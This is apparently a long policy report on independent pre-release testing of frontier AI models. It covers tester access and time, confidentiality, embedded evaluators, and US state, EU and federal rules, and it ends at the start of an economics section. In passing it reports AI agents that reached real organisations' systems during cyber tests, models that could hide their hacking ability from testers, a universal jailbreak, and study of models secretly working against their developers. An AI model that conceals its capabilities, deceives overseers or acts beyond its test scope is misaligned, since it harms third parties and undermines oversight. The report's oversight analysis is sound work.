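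White-box access lets testers examine a model's weights and internal calculations. It offers the best chance of catching a model that hides its hacking ability, because testers no longer depend on its written output. They don't need a copy of the weights, since the analysis can run on the developer's servers. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying these methods on a closed model.

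They combine these forms of access with information and time into three levels:

- AL1 covers black-box access, including versions without safeguards and the chain of thought, with basic information about the model. They consider it suitable for minor updates and low-risk models.
- AL2 adds further training, word probabilities and detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests. It suits a model with a significant jump in ability.
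- AL3 adds white-box access and full internal reports, for cases in which the decision to release depends on the test.

By these criteria, testers should get at least AL2 access to a model that newly crosses a developer's top cyber threshold. Charnock and colleagues believe companies could already provide this. They based the levels on public information, so some testers may already have better access than they assumed.

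Even with deeper access, it is hard to predict how a model will behave in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the test settings.

### Why developers limit access

Developers worry that testers will leak secrets. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a description of how a tester defeated a classifier would help an attacker do the same. Charnock and colleagues also consider a malicious tester who uses an unrestricted model to carry out a cyberattack, and an honest tester who works for several companies and unintentionally passes on what they learned at one.

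Testers' security has been imperfect. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March. The key worked only for public models, but the thieves used $600,000 of credits, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, and nobody noticed for weeks. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR treated both as near misses, increased its spending on security, and believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. It already used six levels of confidentiality to limit who knows what, as described in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

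These incidents are a good reason to keep the weights and unreleased models on the developer's own servers, but a weaker one to stop testers from examining them there. Charnock and colleagues point to precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of every file a visitor opens, and supervised reading rooms. These take time from the developer's staff, who may be busy with a launch.

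Testing can also endanger uninvolved organisations. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real organisations' systems during cyber tests, and Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026) reports that the company announced on 31 August that it was resuming them, the day before it released Mythos 5.1. Unless the tests had restarted well before the announcement, external testers had almost no time to measure that model's hacking ability.

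The incidents justify pausing tests until the test environment is secure. But they aren't a reason to prefer internal testing to external testing, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own tests. A developer that stops outside tests because of such an incident but continues similar tests itself loses the independent check and still runs a similar risk.

### How long testers get

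Developers rarely publish testing periods in a consistent form. The table draws on Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, METR's *Updates*, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

| Work | Time at the tester's disposal | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research and UK AISI on Claude Sonnet 4.5, before release | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
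| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days | Anthropic's card |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Six days over three visits | Reuters |
| One METR employee on Anthropic's internal monitoring | Three weeks | METR |
| One METR and one Redwood employee on OpenAI's internal monitoring | Three weeks | METR |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outsiders more than that.

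With three weeks or less, they argue, a tester usually has to rely on existing tools and can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. In cybersecurity, this favours testers who prepare in advance. UK AISI needed five months to build its Zero Energy range, so a tester who starts when the model arrives can't build anything comparable. Even a narrow test can take longer than planned. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps in the data.

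One drawback of a longer test is that the developer may change the model or its safeguards before release. UK AISI ran into this problem with GPT-5.5. After six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerability and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly verify the final configuration. A long test of the bare model followed by a short test of the final safeguards would mostly solve this problem.

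Delay is a real problem for developers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and twenty business days of testing, or four weeks, would take up more than a third of that interval. The delay could be much shorter if outsiders worked alongside the company's own testers, which is another reason to involve them early.

### Secrecy and the right to review a report

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with testers. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and under the published terms, unreleased models, their outputs and the contract terms are confidential. Testers may publish non-commercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval first.

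One excerpt exempts results from confidentiality if they come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. But OpenAI doesn't sell the version without safeguards, so on a plain reading, the results from that version, which best measure a model's hacking ability, remain confidential after the launch. The same excerpt ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then a result would be of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust the model.

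OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. For the Sol evaluation, METR informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material and would not approve conclusions about safety. METR reported that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. METR's report on Sol and its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carried the same notice about OpenAI's right of approval.

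The report on the Hugging Face attack involved more compromise. METR and Redwood told readers that they had edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by the findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. A developer's veto can affect a report even if the developer never uses it, because testers who want to be invited back will think about it as they write.

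METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, an assessment of AI agents working inside companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and non-public evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence became public but had no editorial control, according to METR (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independently of product launches. This reduces the pressure of a release date, but an assessment on its own schedule can miss a model that is about to go on sale.

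Some secrecy is necessary in this field, and METR itself considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for confidential details. The public mainly needs to know what the tester concluded and whether the developer removed anything that affected those conclusions.

### Who pays testers and who can end their access

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, directly or with credits for its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although a commercial firm that hopes for another contract still has a reason not to upset its client.

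METR accepts no payment for its assessments. It says it is funded mainly by donations, including from UK AISI, and accepts none from employees of leading AI companies. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It also uses large amounts of free computing credits from developers, and the $600,000 of stolen credits came from one of these grants. METR still depends on developers for access. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on its model evaluations, 12 of which it carried out in partnership with the developer. The other three had no company involvement, and all covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

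Only the developer can grant access to an unreleased closed model, so it has leverage even over testers it doesn't pay. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Governments are in a similar position, since OpenAI describes its agreements with the American centre and UK AISI as voluntary.

A developer's treatment of its own staff can also affect outside testing. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. If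 so, testers could lose some of their best sources of information, whatever the terms of their contracts.

### The condition of the American centre

A government tester should be less exposed to these pressures because it needs neither the developers' money nor their future business. But the American centre, now called CAISI, is poorly placed to use this advantage. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). METR recently raised seven times CAISI's annual budget.

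The centre also has no permanent director. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. Meanwhile, the centre has stopped publishing its research.

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Formally, the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. Critics fear the change will politicise its work and officials could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could give the small, neglected centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

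A larger budget would let the centre run more demanding cyber tests, but the public would gain little if the government didn't publish the results. The White House has already tried to decide when UK AISI may see American models, which makes the critics' concern more credible. Publishing results again, including unwelcome ones, would be the best evidence against that concern.

### Embedded evaluators

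On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Evaluators embedded in this way work over a longer period and can look at how the company trains, tests and deploys its models. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

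Anthropic first chose Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. By that standard, Accenture has a clear conflict of interest, even if its staff do careful work.

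Control over publication was harder to settle. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some talks appeared to have changed. The companies were also considering having employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

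A week later, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR may say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that other METR researchers who work with Anthropic cannot see the embedded team's work.

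This is a major improvement on METR's earlier position. The forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quoted METR as saying it did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments with developers. But according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A firm hired to test a single model's hacking ability would probably fall into the lowest tier, so the new freedom to publish without approval may not apply to the tests that matter most before a cyber-capable model is released.

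Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs noted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners, a comparison Anthropic had invited. He expected METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. But John Strand, who had doubted in August that AI companies would act responsibly unprompted, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

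OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The details come from thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

- Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This is narrower than METR had proposed.
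- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it may not publish results about models that the company uses only internally.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Goodfire's work could give outsiders something close to the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues had not found in January. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that it also resembles ordinary contract work for OpenAI.

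Apollo has negotiated reasonably strong publication terms. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from an OpenAI employee, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against mistakes and gossip, but makes it easier for OpenAI to keep an employee's account out of the report. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

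Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat system, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. The three dismissed employees called the conditions unacceptable. They are in a dispute with the company, but the published terms support their complaint that evaluators do not get employee-level access.

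OpenAI says the first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments or measures how much its models could help someone attack a third party. OpenAI could therefore host all four teams and still release a cyber-capable model whose hacking ability no outsider had tested.

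## What the law requires and how it has been enforced

No American law in force in December 2026 requires a developer to let outsiders test a model before releasing it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outsiders were involved in assessing a model. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 will require the same from January 2027. The European Union's code of practice goes further by committing developers that sign it to outside evaluations of their riskiest models, with two exceptions.

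| Rule | Outside test before release? | Disclosure of outside testing? | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | No | Yes, its extent | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813, from January 2027 | No, voluntary assessments | No | A state agency runs the scheme | None for skipping an assessment |
| California AB 1405, registry due by January 2029 | No, it regulates auditors | No | The same agency, which can refer cases to the Attorney General | Removal from the registry, plus any penalty after referral |
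| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Yes, its extent | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | No, but a yearly audit from 2028 | Yes, its extent | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | Yes, to the European Commission | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
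| US federal review and accord | No, voluntary | No binding duty | Nobody | None |

### Which companies and dangers the state laws cover

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 share most of their definitions. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning. The duty to disclose outside evaluators applies only to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company can release a frontier model without that disclosure. A model trained with less computing is not covered by any of the three laws, regardless of its hacking ability. California's lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

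The laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A hundred separate intrusions that each caused $50 million in damage would not qualify, even though the total would be $5 billion.

The definition also treats hacking more leniently than weapons. Expert-level assistance from the model is enough for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but for hacking the model must carry out the attack itself, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang uses a model to write its exploits but directs the attack itself, the cyber part of the definition may not apply.

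OpenAI's "Critical" level fits this definition fairly well because it describes attacks without human intervention. "High" fits less well, since a model can reach that level by removing bottlenecks for human attackers. A developer could argue that its tests of how much a model helps human hackers are not assessments of catastrophic risk and that the law doesn't require it to summarise them.

### What California requires in a model card

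Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A model card that contains this information meets the requirement.

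A developer that used no outside tester can therefore comply by saying so in one sentence. The statute doesn't explicitly require a developer to report that no outside tester was involved, but omitting this would be harder to defend, since no involvement is also an "extent" of involvement.

The statute also does not require the developer to name the tester, the version tested, the state of the safeguards or the date the work finished. The disclosure it does require reliably reveals only the first of the five meanings of "released without independent testing" set out at the start, which is that no outsider was involved. For example, the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 named several outside testers, but readers could not tell whether any outsider had measured the bare model's hacking ability.

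Secret government tests are even easier to leave out of published documents. A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction, but only as far as those same concerns allow. SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body. If a testing agreement with the American centre, CAISI, barred a company from mentioning a test, the company could argue that the agreement overrode its duty to disclose.

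Under the statute, giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can send an unfinished model to testers without first publishing a report. Releasing a model to a few vetted customers does count, because the model is then available to third parties for use. Restricted products such as GPT-6 Cyber therefore get no exemption for having few customers.

### When a promise of outside testing becomes binding

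SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. The developer chooses that approach, but the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer violates its framework.

The law therefore gives some force to promises that were previously voluntary, but how much depends heavily on their wording. If a company's framework promised an outside test of every model above a certain level, releasing such a model without one would be a violation. OpenAI's conditional promise would be much harder to enforce, because the Attorney General would need evidence that OpenAI had judged outside testing to be warranted and that suitable testers were available.

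This gives companies a reason to promise little, since a precise commitment creates a legal risk that a vague one avoids. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring developers to publish any material change to a framework, with a justification, within 30 days. But a developer might change its policy, release the model and publish the change four weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that the published framework remained binding until the company replaced it, but the statute doesn't expressly settle the point.

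The ban on materially false or misleading statements is easier to apply. It covers a developer's claims about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, and its compliance with its framework. A company would probably violate the ban by claiming independent testing that never took place, and might violate it by presenting a test of safeguards as a test of hacking ability. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

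### California's enforcement powers

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and the statute does not explain how to count violations. The cap equals 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that can be fined and is less than the $1.2 million in API credits that OpenAI's Linux exploits cost. The statute gives the Attorney General no power to block a release or withdraw a model.

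Enforcement also depends on detecting violations, and an outsider can see that a model card omits evaluators but not that a developer ignored an internal rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without robust third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the warning in California's own expert report on frontier AI that "transparency alone is insufficient". The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint supports this argument, because outsiders could read OpenAI's framework but not the evidence behind its claim of compliance.

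An earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped the requirement before passing the bill.

Employees are the other likely source of evidence. SB 53 protects those who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. An employee who sues over retaliation needs to show only that the report probably contributed to it, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The law covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities,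 and managers or colleagues with authority over the problem, but not reports to outside testers. An employee who tells an outside tester that a developer has withheld test logs would therefore have a much weaker claim under this statute than one who tells the Attorney General.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the law defines these incidents narrowly. Most categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The July attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would depend largely on whether the agents had deceived the company in this sense. The reports are exempt from the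 state's public records law, but from January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that doesn't name companies.

### Rules for auditors without a duty to use them

In September 2026, California passed two more laws about independent assessment. Neither obliges a developer to submit a model.

California's law on AI auditors, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must not seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit, and must decline the work if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

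This standard applies only to auditors, so a developer that hires none avoids it. If the work of embedded evaluators counted as a covered audit, Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would be an obvious problem under the standard.

Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems and models. They must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as the first such law in the country. The law takes effect in January 2027.

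A more ambitious June draft would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and one for systems that substantially exceed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysis. Even under that draft, a company would not have been liable merely for failing to meet a standard. SB 813 could help developers find credible testers and help customers recognise them. It will do little about developers that want to avoid testing, unless customers or insurers begin to insist on an assessment.

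### New York's office and its power to write rules

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law much closer to California's. It cut both maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The bill as introduced also required large developers to hire third-party auditors. That requirement was removed, as it had been in California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

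The disclosure clause in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is almost identical to California's. A large developer must state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and can do so in a model card. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, while California gives them 15 days after discovery.

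The more important difference is the new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which can adopt rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. On a fairly natural reading, the office could require model cards to name each outside tester, the version tested and the date the test finished, without new legislation. Companies would probably challenge a rule requiring the tests themselves, since the office's stated powers over developers concern information.

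New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not testing. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it lacks a valid statement.

### Illinois' yearly audit

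Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' law on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

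The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency reports, but doesn't have to test any models. A developer could release a "Critical" model without outside testing, break no rules and pass an audit months later, provided its framework allowed the release and its model card was accurate.

The audit would still make disclosures more reliable. The rules it covers require the company to report how far evaluators were involved and to comply with the framework, so the auditor can check both against internal records. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. With that access, it could investigate a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex far better than an outside campaign group could.

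Illinois' rules on auditor independence are also fairly strict. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the outcome. The auditor's report must describe its methods, the material it reviewed, any conflicts of interest, the developer's internal controls and any material deviations from the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

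The developer makes those redactions, and the state's emergency agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted version. The law allows redactions only on the usual grounds, such as trade secrets and national security, but enforcement officials would need another way to see what the company had removed.

Wilson Sonsini notes that most provisions of the Illinois law take effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit provisions take effect a year later. During 2027, a developer must publish a summary of the assessments it did under its framework, even though Illinois does not yet require it to have a framework. This should matter little for large companies that already publish one under California's law.

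The maximum penalties match New York's, and only the Attorney General can bring a case. Skipping the audit is itself a violation. A company facing a $3 million fine for a repeated refusal might decide that paying was cheaper than opening its records, although a public lawsuit would also damage its reputation.

### The European Union's rule on outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, one-tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce its risks, but it does not require an outsider to do the testing. A recital, which guides interpretation but creates no duty, mentions both internal and independent external testing.

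The stricter rule is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter lists cyber offence among the risks that signatories must always assess. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories promise to have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own evaluations. These evaluations are part of the full risk assessment that signatories must complete before putting the model on the European market.

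The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier model. Roughly, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must have no reason to expect greater risk from differences between the two. The exception spares developers from repeating expensive tests after a minor update. A model that is the first to reach its developer's top cyber threshold could hardly qualify.

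The second exception applies if the developer searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot appoint one. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. An evaluator is qualified if it has expertise in the risk and in testing models, keeps information secure and agrees to protect commercial secrets. Several evaluators of hacking ability already work with the leading developers, so a large company would struggle to use this exception unless all of those evaluators were too busy or refused its terms.

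A signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. If no outsider evaluated the model, the report must explain which exception applied. The public receives a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public may therefore not learn that a model lacked outside evaluation, or why.

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rule on evaluators. Meta refused to sign.

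Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission can't fine a company simply for breaking the Code, but a signatory that ignores Appendix 3.5 loses its easiest defence under Article 55. Meta has not signed, so it has no duty to follow the appendix, but it must show by other adequate means that its evaluations satisfy the Act.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers are much stronger than those of the American states, although withdrawing a model whose weights are already public would achieve little.

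### The federal government's voluntary review

The United States has no federal statute that requires outside testing of frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 provided for a voluntary federal review before release. The administration finalised the framework for this review in August but had not published it as of September. Outsiders therefore could not check which models it covered, how long the government had to test them, or what a company should do after a bad result.

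The review reportedly covers only closed models, although testing before release matters most for open ones. The reason may be practical, since a voluntary scheme depends on cooperation and the government has much less influence over foreign companies, which publish many of the leading open models.

On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House that calls for internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary, and no authority can enforce it. However, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive claims, which could include a company's false claim to follow the accord. Under the accord, a company could still choose a narrow audit that included no test of hacking ability.

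### Federal orders and requests outside the review

The administration's strongest action in 2026 was its June export directive, which cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive did not depend on the voluntary review, and the government could issue it without showing that Anthropic had skipped a test or broken a promise.

The directive nevertheless affected testing. Anthropic reportedly offered the government expanded early access as part of the settlement. A company has a strong reason to accept a nominally voluntary review if it knows the government can suddenly close its foreign markets. But an order against foreign access could also exclude testers such as UK AISI, along with hostile intelligence services, unless the government made an exception.

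The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to delay UK AISI's access to new models. Such requests are quick and flexible, which can be useful when a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, but they make it difficult to hold anyone accountable. Companies and the public can read a statute and go to court over it, whereas outsiders may not learn when the government made a private request, what evidence it had or whether the company agreed.

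### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known, including over the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. California can recover a penalty only through a civil lawsuit, which would normally leave a public record, so a secret fine is unlikely. A confidential investigation is still quite possible. New York and Illinois have no enforcement record because their laws have not yet taken effect.

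In September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation could show whether the companies' safety claims matched their internal evidence. No resulting penalty has been made public. For a first deceptive practice, the FTC usually seeks an order governing the company's future conduct, and large civil penalties tend to follow only if the company violates that order.

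The European Commission has sent developers requests for information, an ordinary first step that does not mean it has found a violation. No fine under the rules for general-purpose models is publicly known, and the Commission had held the power to impose one for only four months by December.

The absence of penalties is weak evidence that developers have complied, because the laws are new, some of the relevant facts are secret, and until August only California could fine a developer under a frontier AI law.

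### A "Critical" model released in December 2026

Suppose a large American developer with annual revenue of €20 billion releases a model on 15 December 2026. The model took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and the company rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity. In the model card, the company reports its own tests in full and discloses that no outsider tested the model. The company sells the model in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, and has signed the Code of Practice.

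California's Attorney General could not act on the missing test alone, because the model card discloses it. Any case would depend on what the company had promised in its framework. If it had promised an outside test of every "Critical" model, the Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million. If it had promised an outside test only when it judged one warranted, the state would first have to show that the company had made that judgement. If it had promised no outside test, there would be no violation. The Attorney General could not use SB 53 to take the model off the market in any of these cases.

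If the company had been less honest in its model card, its legal exposure would be only modestly greater. For breaking a clear promise, omitting the required statement about evaluators and falsely claiming elsewhere that outsiders had tested the model, it would face a maximum penalty of $3 million if a court counted these as three violations.

New York and Illinois could not act on the December release because it came before their laws took effect. Both states would require a new report when the company released its next model or a substantially modified version. If OpenAI kept to the pace of its last two Astra releases, the next report would be due by the end of February 2027. Illinois' first audit, in 2028, would probably focus on later conduct.

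The FTC would have little basis for a deception case against a model card that openly states the model was not independently tested, but a much stronger case if the company advertised the model as "independently tested". The American testing centre could ask for access, but the published descriptions of its agreements include no requirement that the company wait for a result before releasing the model. UK AISI could also only ask for access.

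The Commerce Department could try to restrict foreign access, as it did with Mythos 5. It would need a legal basis in export control, but it would not have to show that the company broke a testing rule. Such an order could take effect within hours and cost the company far more than a state penalty, but American customers could keep using the untested model.

In Europe, the company would have to justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office. If this was its first "Critical" model, it almost certainly could not use the exception for similarly safe models. If it had released another "Critical" model in September, it could compare the two, but only if the new model scored no higher on the relevant benchmarks. That would be hard to show for a model the company had just advertised as its most capable yet. To use the other exception, it would need evidence that it had searched early and found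 no qualified evaluator.

Without a valid exception, the Commission could demand the test records, appoint independent experts to evaluate the model and require the company to restrict or withdraw it in Europe. If it established a breach of the Act, it could fine the company up to €600 million, the Act's limit of 3% of the company's turnover. It would first have to give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond, so it could not impose a fine before Christmas.

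The company could avoid most of this by launching only in the United States, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The Act's duties would then begin when it put the model on the European market, and American customers might have been using it for months by then.

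## How a developer that skips outside testing could be held to account

If a developer skips outside testing, customers may think worse of its model, or an authority may penalize the developer. Economists have studied the first possibility since 1981, and under the right conditions customers' reactions are enough to make a law unnecessary.

### When silence counts as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. They assumed that sellers know how good their products are, can prove it at no cost, and can stay silent but cannot lie, and that buyers know all this. In an example with AI models, safety scores run from 0 to 100, developers are spread evenly along that scale, and each developer earns an amount equal to the score buyers believe it has.

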